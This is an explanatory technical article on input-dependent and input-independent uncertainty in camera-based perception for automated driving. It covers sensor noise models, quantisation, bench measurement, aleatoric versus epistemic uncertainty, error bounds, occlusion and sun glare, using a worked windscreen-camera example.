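# Input-dependent and input-independent uncertainty in computer vision, and what each means for reliable perception

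## What uncertainty means for a system that works from images

Computer vision extracts information about the world from images, such as the position of a lane marking or the distance to the next car. These estimates are rarely certain, because electronic noise disturbs the pixel values, objects hide one another, and the software has learned from a limited number of examples. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, a standard reference in engineering, defines uncertainty as the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measured quantity. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes treating all perception this way, as a form of measurement.

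Some of this uncertainty stays about the same size whatever the camera is looking at, and the usual example is the random noise that a sensor's electronics add to each pixel. Statisticians call such uncertainty homoscedastic, or input-independent. Uncertainty that varies with the scene, as when a low sun shines into the lens, is called heteroscedastic, or input-dependent. An engineer can measure input-independent uncertainty once and rely on that measurement afterwards, but needs to know the size of input-dependent uncertainty under the machine's current conditions.

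### A camera and the car ahead

For example, a camera behind a car's windscreen might capture thirty images a second. Each image, *x*, is a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A neural network uses *x* to produce an estimate *f*(*x*) of the distance to the car ahead. The true distance is *y*, and the error is *e* = *f*(*x*) − *y*. In this example, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 m in clear frames and 2 m in frames with sun glare. These figures, and any later ones derived from them, are illustrative.

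An error can have a systematic part and a random part. If someone fitted the camera at a slight tilt, the estimate may come out too long by a similar amount in frame after frame. That offset is the bias, *b*(*x*). An engineer who identifies it can subtract it, although, as Czarnecki and Salay note, some doubt remains about whether the correction is adequate. What scatters around the offset is the random error, and its expected square is the error variance:

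*b*(*x*) = E[*e* | *x*]

σ²(*x*) = E[(*e* − *b*(*x*))² | *x*]

E stands for the expected value, and the bar means "given". "Given *x*" means considering all the moments at which the camera would deliver this image, or one that differs only by pixel noise. The true distance varies across these moments, and σ²(*x*) measures how widely the errors scatter. Its square root, σ(*x*), is the standard error, in metres. The expected squared error is *b*(*x*)² + σ²(*x*).

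Uncertainty is homoscedastic if the error variance σ²(*x*) is the same number σ² for every image *x*, and heteroscedastic if it changes with *x*. The example camera's uncertainty is heteroscedastic, because its error variance is 0.04 m² in clear frames and 4 m² in glare, a hundred times as much. Individual errors can still differ when uncertainty is homoscedastic. One frame may be off by 5 cm and the next by 30 cm, but both errors come from distributions with the same spread, which may be large or small.

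*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between input-independent (homoscedastic) and input-dependent (heteroscedastic) noise with two artificial data sets whose input is a single number, *x*. In both, the outputs scatter around the curve cos(1.5π*x*). The noise in the homoscedastic set has a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. In the heteroscedastic set, the standard deviation is 0.4 · |cos(1.5π*x*)|, so it is 0.4 at *x* = 0 and zero at *x* = 1/3, where the curve crosses zero.

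Real instruments usually have both input-dependent and input-independent uncertainty. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) uses a test function with both, *x* sin(*x*) + ε₁*x* + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are random terms of equal variance *s*². If the two terms are independent, the total variance is *s*²(1 + *x*²). At *x* = 0 the input-dependent term ε₁*x* vanishes and only ε₂ is left. At *x* = 10 the standard deviation is about ten times as large, and ε₂ contributes about one per cent of the variance.

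### Two words from regression statistics

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the words "homoscedastic" and "heteroscedastic" in 1905, according to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (H)*. Pearson grouped measurements into "arrays", each holding the values of one variable that go with a given value of another. He called a system homoscedastic if all its arrays scattered equally about their means, and heteroscedastic otherwise. The words come from the Greek *skedastos*, "capable of being scattered", with *homo-* for "same" and *hetero-* for "other". Many writers prefer a *k* in the middle, arguing that the words came straight from Greek.

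For a long time, input-dependent uncertainty was mainly a nuisance to people who fitted lines to data. A line fitted by ordinary least squares is still right on average when the variance changes with the input, but the usual formulas give the wrong precision for it. White (1980), in *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, gave economists a correction to these formulas that doesn't require a model of σ²(*x*), the variance as a function of the input.

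Someone who has to act on a single estimate needs to know how uncertain that estimate is. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a neural network a second output that estimates the noise variance σ²(*x*) alongside the value. Bishop and Qazaz soon found, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, that the standard way of training such networks underestimates the noise, because the fitted curve follows some of the noise in the data.

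Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the two terms into deep learning for images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They also provided a loss function that lets a network learn σ²(*x*) without uncertainty labels. They used depth estimation to show why vision needs heteroscedastic uncertainty. A network should give a confident prediction for an image with rich texture and strong vanishing lines, but a very uncertain one for an image of a featureless wall. They wrote that a constant noise value was of less practical interest.

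### Noise in the image, and doubt about the answer

Researchers use "input uncertainty" to mean noise in the input, but a newcomer may take it to mean uncertainty that depends on the input. *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) uses the first meaning. Its method gives each input value its own standard deviation, so a pixel might read 120 ± 2, and computes how this spread travels through the network to the output. Heteroscedastic uncertainty concerns the output, such as how uncertain the distance is, given the image. The word "homoscedastic" can also describe either the input or the output. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating noise levels, has an experiment on "homoscedastic input noise", which is noise of constant size added to the inputs.

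The clear frame and the glare frame show how much noise in the image can differ from uncertainty about the distance. If the electronics add a random error of about two grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, to each pixel in both frames, the frames are equally noisy. But the outline of the car ahead differs from the road by a hundred grey levels in the clear frame and by only five in the glare frame, because stray light has washed out the contrast. The standard error of the distance is ten times as large in the glare frame. Where the sun drives pixels to their maximum value, they may stop fluctuating, so the noise there falls to zero even though those pixels no longer carry any information about the car.

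*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) treats sensor noise as independent of both scene and viewer, and contrasts it with the uncertainty caused by occlusion, where one object hides another. According to the paper, even with a noise-free camera of infinite resolution, a system could not predict exactly what will appear in a part of the scene that has been out of sight.

Measurements on trained models confirm that predicted uncertainty can fall as image damage increases. *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2024) tested methods that rebuild a scene from photographs by training them on degraded pictures. Adding more random pixel noise raised the variance that the methods predicted for their rendered pixels. Adding more blur lowered it, even though blur destroys edges and fine detail. Blurred pictures vary less from pixel to pixel, so the methods predicted each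 pixel's colour with less uncertainty. Colour is easier to predict than distance, so the result should not be assumed to hold for depth estimates, but it does show that low predicted variance cannot be taken as a sign of a good picture.

Even when a network receives the noise level as an extra input, its uncertainty estimate may not change when the noise does. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tested this with several common methods on a toy classification task, training at one noise level and then raising it. With three of the methods, the uncertainty estimates hardly changed. They did change with ensembles, which are groups of networks trained from different random starting points, and with Flipout, which replaces the network's fixed weights with probability distributions.

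### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A second pair of terms divides uncertainty differently, by where it comes from and whether more training data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, remains however much more data of the same kind the model learns from. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from the model's limited knowledge, usually because its training data were limited. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone about to toss a coin cannot say whether it will land heads or tails, while someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" but can look it up.

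For the camera, the glare frame is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. A car at 38 m and a car at 42 m may produce washed-out images that no software could tell apart. More glare frames in the training set would teach the network how often each distance occurs, but the two images would remain indistinguishable. Epistemic uncertainty can arise even in perfect light, for example when the camera sees a car transporter with a row of cars on its upper deck. A network that has not been trained on such vehicles may measure the distance to the wrong one. The image is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike those in the training data. Training on examples of transporters would normally fix the problem, though Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes that more data removes epistemic uncertainty in general.

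Kendall and Gal apply "homoscedastic" and "heteroscedastic" only to aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty also differs from image to image, so input-dependent uncertainty can be either kind. The effect of glare, for example, depends on the image but is aleatoric. For a single trained network, a gap in what it has learned acts more like an unknown bias *b*(*x*) on the affected images than like extra scatter. In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate after the fact because, as Nix and Weigend point out, a variance learned from a network's own errors includes both the noise in the data and the faults of the model.

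In tests on artificial data by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks handled noise in the data far better than a gap in its training inputs. They trained the ensemble on 100,000 points per data set and scored its predicted distributions by negative log-likelihood, which is higher (worse) when the model assigns low probability to the true values. With constant noise the ensemble scored −0.88, against −0.90 for the true distribution, and with varying noise it scored −0.11 against −0.15, so it had learned both kinds of aleatoric uncertainty almost perfectly. For a third data set they left a gap in the training inputs and tested across it, and the ensemble scored 36.4 against −1.6 for the true distribution.

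### The typical size of an error, and a bound on it

A standard error of 0.2 m describes the typical size of an error but doesn't limit how large an error can get. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 68.3% of them lie within one standard error and 95.4% within two. At thirty frames a second, the example camera would then be off by more than 0.4 m about 1.4 times per second in clear weather. Even knowing σ(*x*) exactly gives only a rough idea of how large a single error will be. In a simulation where Nix and Weigend set the noise themselves, the correlation between the true σ(*x*) and the size of the errors was only 0.58.

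An error bound is a limit that the error stays within, either always or with a stated probability. Rounding error has a bound that always holds, because rounding a signal within the sensor's range to the nearest whole grey level shifts it by at most half a level. Most other errors can be bounded only with a stated probability, and the bound then depends heavily on what one can assume about rare events. Suppose that an unbiased distance estimate has a standard error of 0.2 m in clear frames, and that its error may exceed the bound only once in a million such frames. If the errors are Gaussian, the bound is 4.9 standard errors, or just under 1 m. If only the variance is known, the best general guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/*k*² of the errors are *k* or more standard errors from zero. One in a million then requires *k* = 1,000, which gives a bound of 200 m, too large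 to be useful on a road.

The Gaussian assumption is not a safe default either. Nix and Weigend also trained their network to predict the light intensity of a laser. On the training data, 94.9% of the errors fell within two predicted standard errors, close to the roughly 95% expected from a Gaussian. On about 24,000 new points, only 88.0% did. Errors beyond this range were therefore more than twice as common as the predicted uncertainty implied. This is a failure of calibration, which is the agreement between a model's predicted uncertainty and its actual errors.

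A probabilistic bound must also specify the population its probability refers to. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, the share of all cases in which the true value lies inside the stated interval, from conditional coverage, the same share for a given input. They compare conditional coverage to a patient's question about how reliable a test is in her own case rather than on average. Suppose 5% of the example camera's frames have glare, the errors are Gaussian, and the system always states its estimate ± 0.5 m. The interval then contains the true distance in about 95% of all frames but only about 20% of the frames with glare.

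Safety engineers need a bound on the error because they have to plan for the worst case they have not excluded. If the camera reports a distance of 30 m and the error cannot exceed 1 m, the braking system can plan for 29 m. The standard error alone does not give a maximum error to subtract. The most harmful errors may also be very different from typical ones. Kendall and Gal cite the first death in a car with an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Czarnecki and Salay propose that the safety analysis of an automated vehicle set bounds on the uncertainty of each fact the vehicle must perceive, separately for different driving situations, at levels that keep the risk of a crash reasonable.

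## Sensor noise and quantisation

Electronic noise is the usual example of input-independent uncertainty, but pixels are also noisy because light arrives irregularly and the camera rounds each measurement to a whole number. Following the light through a single pixel shows which of these kinds of noise have a constant size.

### From photons to grey levels

The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard 1288, Release 4.0 Linear* (EMVA, 2021) sets out a method for measuring the noise of sensors and cameras. It models a pixel as a chain of steps. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them, called the quantum efficiency, release one electron each. A capacitor converts the collected charge to a voltage, an amplifier increases the voltage, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number, the grey level. In the linear model, the grey level rises in proportion to the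 number of electrons, with a gain of *K* grey levels per electron.

Photons arrive at random, so two exposures to the same steady light rarely collect the same number. This variation, called shot noise, comes from the physics of light, and no camera design avoids it. The number of photons hitting a pixel and the number of electrons they release both follow Poisson distributions, in which the variance equals the mean. If an average of 200 photons hit a pixel with a quantum efficiency of 50%, they release 100 electrons on average, with a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

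The circuits add dark noise, which a pixel shows even with the lens covered. Heat also releases some electrons, and this dark current fluctuates too. Resetting the capacitor before a reading adds more noise. Costantini and Süsstrunk, in *Virtual Sensor Design*, give the variance of the charge left by the reset as *kTC*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *C* the capacitance. For one femtofarad at room temperature, the standard deviation is about 13 electrons. A sensor can remove most of this reset noise by also reading the reset level and subtracting it from the signal, although the extra circuit adds a little noise. EMVA's model combines all readout and amplifier noise into one normally distributed term with a standard deviation of *d* electrons.

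Quantisation, or rounding, comes last. If all errors up to half a grey level in either direction are equally likely, their variance is 1/12 of a squared grey level and their standard deviation is about 0.29 grey levels.

The variances of independent noise sources add up. Writing *g* for the grey level and *n* for the mean number of electrons that the light releases, the total is

var(*g*) = *K*²(*d*² + *n*) + 1/12

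The gain is squared because multiplying a random quantity by *K* multiplies its variance by *K*². The EMVA standard gives the same sum in different symbols and includes a simulated camera with a gain of 0.1 and dark noise of 30 electrons. In darkness, the formula gives that camera a variance of 0.01 × 900 + 1/12 = 9.08, or a standard deviation of 3.0 grey levels, which matches the figure in the standard.

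### Which terms stay constant

As an illustration, suppose the forward camera has a 12-bit sensor, with grey levels from 0 to 4,095, a gain of 0.1 grey levels per electron and dark noise of 3 electrons. The signal in the table is the mean grey level minus the level in darkness.

| Mean electrons | Signal (grey levels) | Variance from dark noise and rounding | Variance from shot noise | Total noise (grey levels) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
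|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 17 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.17 | 10 | 3.2 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Dark noise contributes 0.09 to the variance and rounding contributes 0.083, whatever the brightness, so both are nearly input-independent. Shot noise grows with the signal and exceeds the other two combined above about 17 electrons, a signal of less than two grey levels. Most of the sensor noise therefore varies with the image in all but the darkest parts of a picture. *HDR Denoising and Deblurring by Learning Spatio-temporal Distortion Models* (2020) reports measurements in which noise increased with the signal on every sensor tested.

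Bright pixels are noisier than dim ones but more informative. Between 100 and 10,000 electrons, the signal grows a hundredfold and the noise about ninefold, so the uncertainty falls from 11% of the signal to 1%. The signal-to-noise ratio rises in direct proportion to the number of electrons in very dim light, where dark noise and rounding dominate, and with the square root of that number in bright light.

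Shot noise also depends on the input in an unusually simple way. For this camera, the noise variance is 0.17 plus 0.1 times the signal in grey levels, whether the pixel shows a car, a road or a cloud. An engineer who knows those two constants can estimate the noise in any unsaturated pixel from its reading alone.

### A scale on which the noise is constant

Taking the square root of *N*, the number of electrons in one exposure, makes the variance of shot noise nearly constant. A smooth function multiplies a small error in its input by the function's slope. The slope of 2√*N* is 1/√*N*, and shot noise has a standard deviation of about √*N*, so the standard deviation after the transform is about 1 at both 100 and 10,000 electrons.

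The approximation is poor when the counts are very low. The statistician Francis Anscombe improved it by adding a constant, which gives 2√(*N* + 3/8). To allow for dark noise and rounding as well, one can add their variances in electrons, which are 9 and 8.3 for the example camera. The result, 2√(*N* + 17.3), has a standard deviation close to 1 over most of the sensor's range. Software that assumes constant noise, such as a least-squares fit or a simple denoising filter, can then work on the transformed values.

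The transform changes the scale but doesn't remove any uncertainty. One unit on the new scale corresponds to about 11 electrons in the dim pixel and about 100 in the bright one. Whether pixel noise counts as homoscedastic therefore depends partly on the units. For the same reason, the signal-to-noise ratio of a camera's output can mislead. *Standard 1288, Release 4.0 General* (EMVA, 2021), a companion document for non-linear cameras, shows that if the output follows the square root of the light, its signal-to-noise ratio is twice that of the light measurement. With 10,000 electrons and shot noise alone, 2√*N* is 200 with a noise of 1, which looks like a precision of one part in 200, although the brightness is still uncertain by one part in 100.

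### When rounding stops acting like noise

Rounding is deterministic, since the same voltage always gives the same grey level. It acts like independent noise only because other noise keeps moving the signal across the boundaries between levels. In EMVA's simulations, random noise of 0.4 grey levels was enough to bring the average of many rounded readings within 0.014 grey levels of the true mean. With much less noise, the reading flips back and forth when the signal is close to a boundary and hardly changes when it is midway between boundaries.

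Few bits and dim light make this worse. If the example camera keeps only 8 of its 12 bits, each grey level covers 160 electrons. A dark patch of road that yields 200 electrons per pixel then lies at 1.25 grey levels, with random noise of only 0.09 levels. In about 99.7% of frames the pixel reads 1, which corresponds to 160 electrons, 40 too few. This error is nearly three times the random noise. It is a bias that averaging over frames barely reduces, and its size depends on the image.

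In a smooth area, neighbouring pixels have the same rounding error, so a gradual change in brightness turns into bands with sharp borders, which an edge detector may wrongly mark as edges. The model fails under saturation, because the error can exceed half a level once a pixel has reached its maximum value.

### Noise and fixed defects

"Camera quality" often refers to both random noise and defects that stay the same from frame to frame. A University of Rochester lecture on sensor noise doesn't count a constant offset as noise. Lens blur isn't noise either, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over several pixels in much the same way in every frame, which loses detail without adding random variation.

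Manufacturing variation also gives each pixel a slightly different reading in darkness and a slightly different sensitivity to light. Engineers often call this "fixed-pattern noise", a term that EMVA considers misleading because the pattern doesn't vary in time. To remove the differences in darkness, Costantini and Süsstrunk describe averaging a series of pictures taken with the shutter closed, then subtracting the average from later pictures with the same exposure time and temperature. A picture of an evenly lit surface gives a similar correction for sensitivity. EMVA removed non-uniformity from its definition of the signal-to-noise ratio in an earlier revision because such corrections can reduce non-uniformity but not temporal noise.

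Uncorrected non-uniformity can still matter in bright images. EMVA's simulated camera has sensitivities that vary by 0.5% between pixels. At 10,000 electrons, that variation amounts to 50 electrons, half the shot noise. At 40,000, both are 200 electrons, and beyond that the fixed pattern is larger. *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) therefore includes sensitivity differences as a third noise term, with a standard deviation proportional to the signal. This suits a simulator of single images, where a fixed pattern and random noise look alike. The distinction matters more for a camera that films the same road thirty times a second, because the pattern doesn't average out across frames.

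### Measuring noise on a bench

The gain and the dark noise do not depend on what the camera is pointed at, so a laboratory can measure both without a scene. EMVA's procedure removes the lens and exposes the sensor to even light, preferably from an integrating sphere, a hollow ball with a white interior that scatters light uniformly. The tester steps through at least 50 levels of exposure, from darkness to the top of the sensor's range, and takes two pictures at each. Fixed differences between pixels appear in both pictures and cancel when the tester subtracts one picture from the other. The temporal noise variance is half the variance of the difference. With a million pixels, two pictures are enough to estimate this variance to about 0.14%.

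The tester then plots the variance against the mean signal. Under the linear model, the points lie on a straight line called the photon transfer curve. Its slope is the gain, and its height at zero signal is the variance in darkness. In the example camera, the variance rises from 1.17 to 100.17 as the signal rises from 10 to 1,000 grey levels, so the slope is 99/990 = 0.1. EMVA fits the line only up to 70% of saturation because the variance becomes unreliable once pixels start to reach their maximum.

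The example camera's variance in darkness is 0.17 squared grey levels. Below 0.24, EMVA considers rounding too dominant for the method to estimate dark noise reliably, so the data sheet may give only an upper limit of 0.40/*K*. For this camera the limit is 4 electrons, while the true value is 3. Using more bits solves the problem. At 14 bits, the gain would be 0.4 and the dark variance 1.5, with only about 5% of that variance coming from rounding.

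Koren uses a quicker method that needs only one unprocessed picture of a test chart with patches of widely differing brightness. An optimiser fits the three noise terms to the variation within each patch. The tester has to first subtract any constant offset that the camera adds to its readings, or the fit cannot recover the dark noise. To test the model, Koren measured a 24-megapixel camera in good light, used the result to simulate a picture with one thirty-second of the light, and compared it with a real picture taken at the corresponding setting. The two pictures differed by about 12% in information capacity, the number of bits that a pixel can convey about an edge with a contrast of 4 to 1. The noise model therefore carried over from bright light to very dim light in this test, though only one camera was tested.

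### What changes after the bench test

A data sheet describes a sensor at particular settings. EMVA requires separate measurements for each gain setting, and extrapolating from one gain to another can be unreliable. *A Unified Framework for Multi-Sensor HDR Video Reconstruction (2013)* reports that simple formulas for how readout noise depends on gain generally fit modern sensors poorly.

Temperature mainly affects the dark current, which rises roughly exponentially as the sensor warms. Earlier releases of the EMVA standard gave the temperature interval over which the current doubled. Release 4 dropped that figure because many modern sensors no longer follow such a simple rule, and it calls only for the measured values. Reporting these values is optional, so a compliant data sheet may describe the noise at only one temperature.

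Dark current often has little effect. The 2013 paper on HDR video treats it as negligible for most modern sensors at exposures under a second. But a camera behind a windscreen can get much hotter than one on a bench. If the example sensor has a dark current of 5 electrons per second at 20 °C, and this doubles every 8 °C, then at 84 °C it would be 256 times as large and would add about 43 electrons during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. Dark noise would rise from 3 electrons to about 7. The signal-to-noise ratio would drop from 9.2 to 7.9 in a pixel with 100 electrons, but it would barely change in a pixel with 10,000.

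Ageing is harder to quantify. According to an article reposted by Image Sensors World (2024), a blog about the sensor industry, ageing circuits can affect noise through the breakdown of insulating layers and through electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal of the wiring. EMVA lets manufacturers publish typical values, values for one component or values guaranteed over the component's lifetime, as long as they make clear which. Only guaranteed lifetime values would cover a car camera after ten years of use.

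The rest of the vehicle can also add noise. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications (2020)* describes a test for interference from the power supply. With the lens covered, the test feeds electrical noise into the supply lines, sweeps its frequency from 50 Hz to 300 kHz and measures the row noise, a disturbance shared by all the pixels in a row. Row noise violates the linear model's assumption that noise is independent between pixels. Independent errors tend to cancel when software combines neighbouring pixels, but an error shared by a whole row does not cancel along that row.

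### Cameras outside the linear model

Many cameras process the image before its noise can be measured. They fill in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, smooth away noise and sharpen edges, and each of these operations makes the errors in nearby pixels depend on one another. Replacing every pixel with the average of a block of nine, for example, cuts the random noise on an evenly lit surface to a third. The camera would score well on noise even though the same filter blurs the outline of a distant car. EMVA excludes cameras that process images in these ways from Release 4.0 Linear.

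A road at the mouth of a tunnel can contain both deep shadow and direct sunlight, so a high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensor combines long exposures for the dark parts with short ones for the bright parts. Skorka, Romanczyk and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors* that automotive sensors mostly run in this mode, whereas the older procedures for measuring noise suit the standard mode.

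Koren notes that the noise jumps and the signal-to-noise ratio drops abruptly where such a sensor switches from one exposure to another. If the example sensor switches at 32,000 electrons to an exposure one-sixteenth as long, the ratio is about 179 just below the switch and about 45 just above it, where the pixel collects only about 2,000 electrons. Two patches of almost equal brightness can therefore differ fourfold in relative noise, which a straight line cannot describe. Adding up several short exposures instead of taking one long one also increases the noise, because every reading adds dark noise. Four readings with 3 electrons of dark noise each give a total of 6 electrons. In the 2020 measurements in *HDR Denoising and Deblurring by Learning Spatio-temporal Distortion Models*, the short-exposure mode had the higher variance on every sensor, up to the point where the long exposure saturated.

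IEEE (2025) published a standard for the image quality of automotive cameras that covers noise, dynamic range and flare. Jähne (2023), who chairs the EMVA committee, explains in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that EMVA added Release 4.0 General because the simple linear model is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras.

Release 4.0 General treats the camera as a black box with photons going in and grey levels coming out. The tester needs to know only the pixel size and the exposure time. The tester takes much the same pictures as for a linear camera, but then fits a smooth curve to the mean grey level as a function of the number of photons, finds its slope at each exposure, and divides the measured noise by that slope. If the noise is 5 grey levels where the curve rises by 0.05 grey levels per photon, the measurement is uncertain by 100 photons.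 Expressing the noise at each light level in photons allows a comparison between cameras with very different processing.

However, the method cannot determine the gain or the absolute quantum efficiency, so the tester cannot tell whether a poor result comes from a sensor that wastes light or from circuits that add noise. The method also still assumes that the noise in one picture is independent of the noise in the next, which rules out cameras that reduce noise by blending successive frames. The tester measures the noise under even light. If a camera smooths flat areas more strongly than edges, its noise on the bench will differ from its noise on a real street, and one curve of noise against brightness cannot describe both.

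## Occlusion and sun glare

Occlusion blocks the light from the car ahead, and glare overwhelms it with light from the sun. In either case, a camera cannot give a precise distance to the car, even if the camera's noise has been measured perfectly. Both effects depend on the scene, so the uncertainty they cause is heteroscedastic, but their error distributions have quite different shapes.

### Partly and fully hidden objects

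One cue to a car's distance is its apparent width. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide that spans 90 pixels is 2,000 × 1.8/90 = 40 m away. If a van hides the right half of the car, the left half still provides some information about distance, but the network has to infer where the right edge lies. A 10% error in the inferred width shifts the distance estimate by about 4 m.

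The detector in *Monocular 3D Object Detection and Box Fitting* (Jörgensen, Zach and Kahl, 2019) uses a single image to estimate 26 values for each object, describing its position, size and orientation, and a standard deviation for each value. It then fits a three-dimensional box to the 26 values, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. Jörgensen and colleagues point out that when only a small part of a vehicle is visible, the network can still predict the typical dimensions of vehicles in its training data, with a higher variance. Letting the variance differ between objects gave more accurate boxes than assuming constant noise. A mean and a larger variance are therefore often a reasonable description of a partly hidden object.

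They work badly for an object that may not be there at all. Suppose that the system has to find the distance to the nearest road user in or beside its lane. The car ahead is in plain view at 60 m, but a van stands at the roadside, and there is a 1-in-20 chance that a pedestrian is behind it, 20 m from the camera. If the standard error is 0.5 m in either case, the distribution of the distance *y* is

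*p*(*y* | *x*) = 0.95 · N(60, 0.5²) + 0.05 · N(20, 0.5²)

where N(*m*, *s*²) is a Gaussian with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. It has a tall peak at 60 m, a small one at 20 m and almost nothing in between. Its mean is 58 m and its variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 40² + 0.5² = 76 m², so a network that outputs only a mean and a variance would ideally give 58 m with a standard error of 8.7 m. A Gaussian with those values puts the chance of a road user within 22 m at about 1 in 50,000, when it is really 1 in 20. Making the pedestrian less likely makes the mismatch worse, because the variance shrinks while the pedestrian's possible position stays the same.

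A better output gives the probability that someone is there and, separately, the person's position if they are. A planner can then slow down for a possible pedestrian at 20 m, whereas it would have little reason to slow down if given an average distance of 58 m.

Weston, Cen and colleagues (2018), in *Probably Unknown*, trained a network to estimate from radar the probability that each 0.3 m wide cell around a vehicle was occupied. The training labels came from laser scanners, which cannot detect what is behind an obstacle such as a bus. For cells beyond the last laser reflection, the researchers therefore trained the network towards a 50% probability of being occupied. The network learned to mark hidden regions as uncertain, which is useful, but the 50% is an assumption that was never checked against how often those regions are occupied. The chance that a particular patch of road behind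 a van holds a person is usually far below one half, so a car that took the 50% literally would hardly move in a city.

### Dirt on the lens

Dirt on the windscreen or lens is too close to be in focus, so a small speck dims a blurred patch of the image. A thick layer of mud blocks the scene completely. *Toward Flare-Free Images* (Kotp and Torki, 2023) describes a related artefact, the "lens orb", which is a blurred spot caused by particles in the lens system. It stays in the same place in the image when the camera moves. Mud hides whatever enters its part of the image until someone cleans it off, whereas a parked van hides a pedestrian for only a second or two as the car drives past. The errors that mud causes in successive frames are therefore linked, and another car that stays in that part of the image may go unseen for a long time.

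Dirt also scatters light. Kotp and Torki write that dirt and scratches produce streaks that radiate from bright lamps or the sun. According to ISO's camera-testing standard, *Photography — Digital cameras — Image flare measurement* (2017), dust and dirt on the lens can greatly increase the measured stray light. A dirty windscreen that looks acceptable under an overcast sky may become nearly opaque to the camera when the sun is low.

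### How the sun spoils an image

Direct sunlight can saturate a pixel. Electronic Design's *OmniVision Launches HDR Automotive Image Sensor, Wafer-Level Camera Module* defines full-well capacity as the largest charge a pixel can hold before it saturates. The example camera has a maximum grey level of 4,095 and a gain of 0.1 grey levels per electron, so it saturates at about 41,000 electrons. Above that, the reading is 4,095 whether the light released 42,000 electrons or 42 million. The reading can therefore only underestimate the brightness, possibly by a huge amount. Where the car and the sky beside it both saturate, the outline between them is lost. A saturated patch affects the distance estimate much as an opaque object in front of the car would.

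Veiling glare reaches pixels far from the sun. Ideally, a point of light in focus would illuminate a single pixel, but as Talvala, Adams and colleagues, in *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*, explain, reflections and scattering inside the lens and camera body send some of its light to all the others. The pattern that one bright point produces is the glare spread function. Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, model the result as

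recorded image = clean image × *T* + *G*

where *T* is the fraction of the light that still arrives where it should and *G* is the added stray light. Both vary across the image. Fog has a similar effect but gets thicker with distance, whereas glare that arises inside the lens affects a near car and a far one equally. Qian and colleagues therefore consider software for removing haze unsuitable for it.

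Lens flare, in the narrow sense, consists of artefacts with a definite shape. Light that bounces between lens elements can form a string of polygons. Kotp and Torki note that these tend to move opposite to the light source. Laminated windscreens can also add ghost images, as Ansys' *External Stray Light Analysis for Automotive Windshields* describes. *FlareX* (2025), a paper on removing flare, includes some example images in which an object detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them once software had removed it. In another image, the detector mistook bicycles for motorcycles until the flare was removed. These images were selected, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

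Glare causes errors that neighbouring pixels share, so averaging over those pixels does little to reduce the errors, as with row noise. For *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), researchers recorded about 21,600 frames with a depth camera in rooms with polished floors, glass walls and glossy tiles, and trained a network on roughly 70% of them. They flipped the training frames horizontally but made no other changes, to preserve the spatial pattern of the glare.

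### Why stray light adds noise

Suppose a pixel on the car ahead collects 1,200 electrons and a pixel on the road beside it collects 1,000. The road pixel's shot noise is √1,000 = 31.6 electrons, so the difference of 200 is 6.3 times the noise. If veiling glare from the sun then adds 50,000 electrons to both pixels, the difference is still 200, but the shot noise rises to √51,000 = 226 electrons, making the difference only 0.9 times the noise.

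| Stray light (electrons) | Road pixel in total (electrons) | Shot noise (electrons) | Signal-to-noise ratio of the pixel | Difference between car and road ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 55 | 55 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 105 | 105 | 1.9 |
| 50,000 | 51,000 | 226 | 226 | 0.9 |

Software that outlines the car by labeling every pixel above 1,100 electrons "car" mislabels about 0.08% of road pixels when there is no glare. If glare adds 50,000 stray electrons to each pixel and the threshold rises by the same amount, the software mislabels about 33%. These figures assume a sensor that can hold 51,000 electrons. The example camera cannot, so its car and road pixels would both read 4,095.

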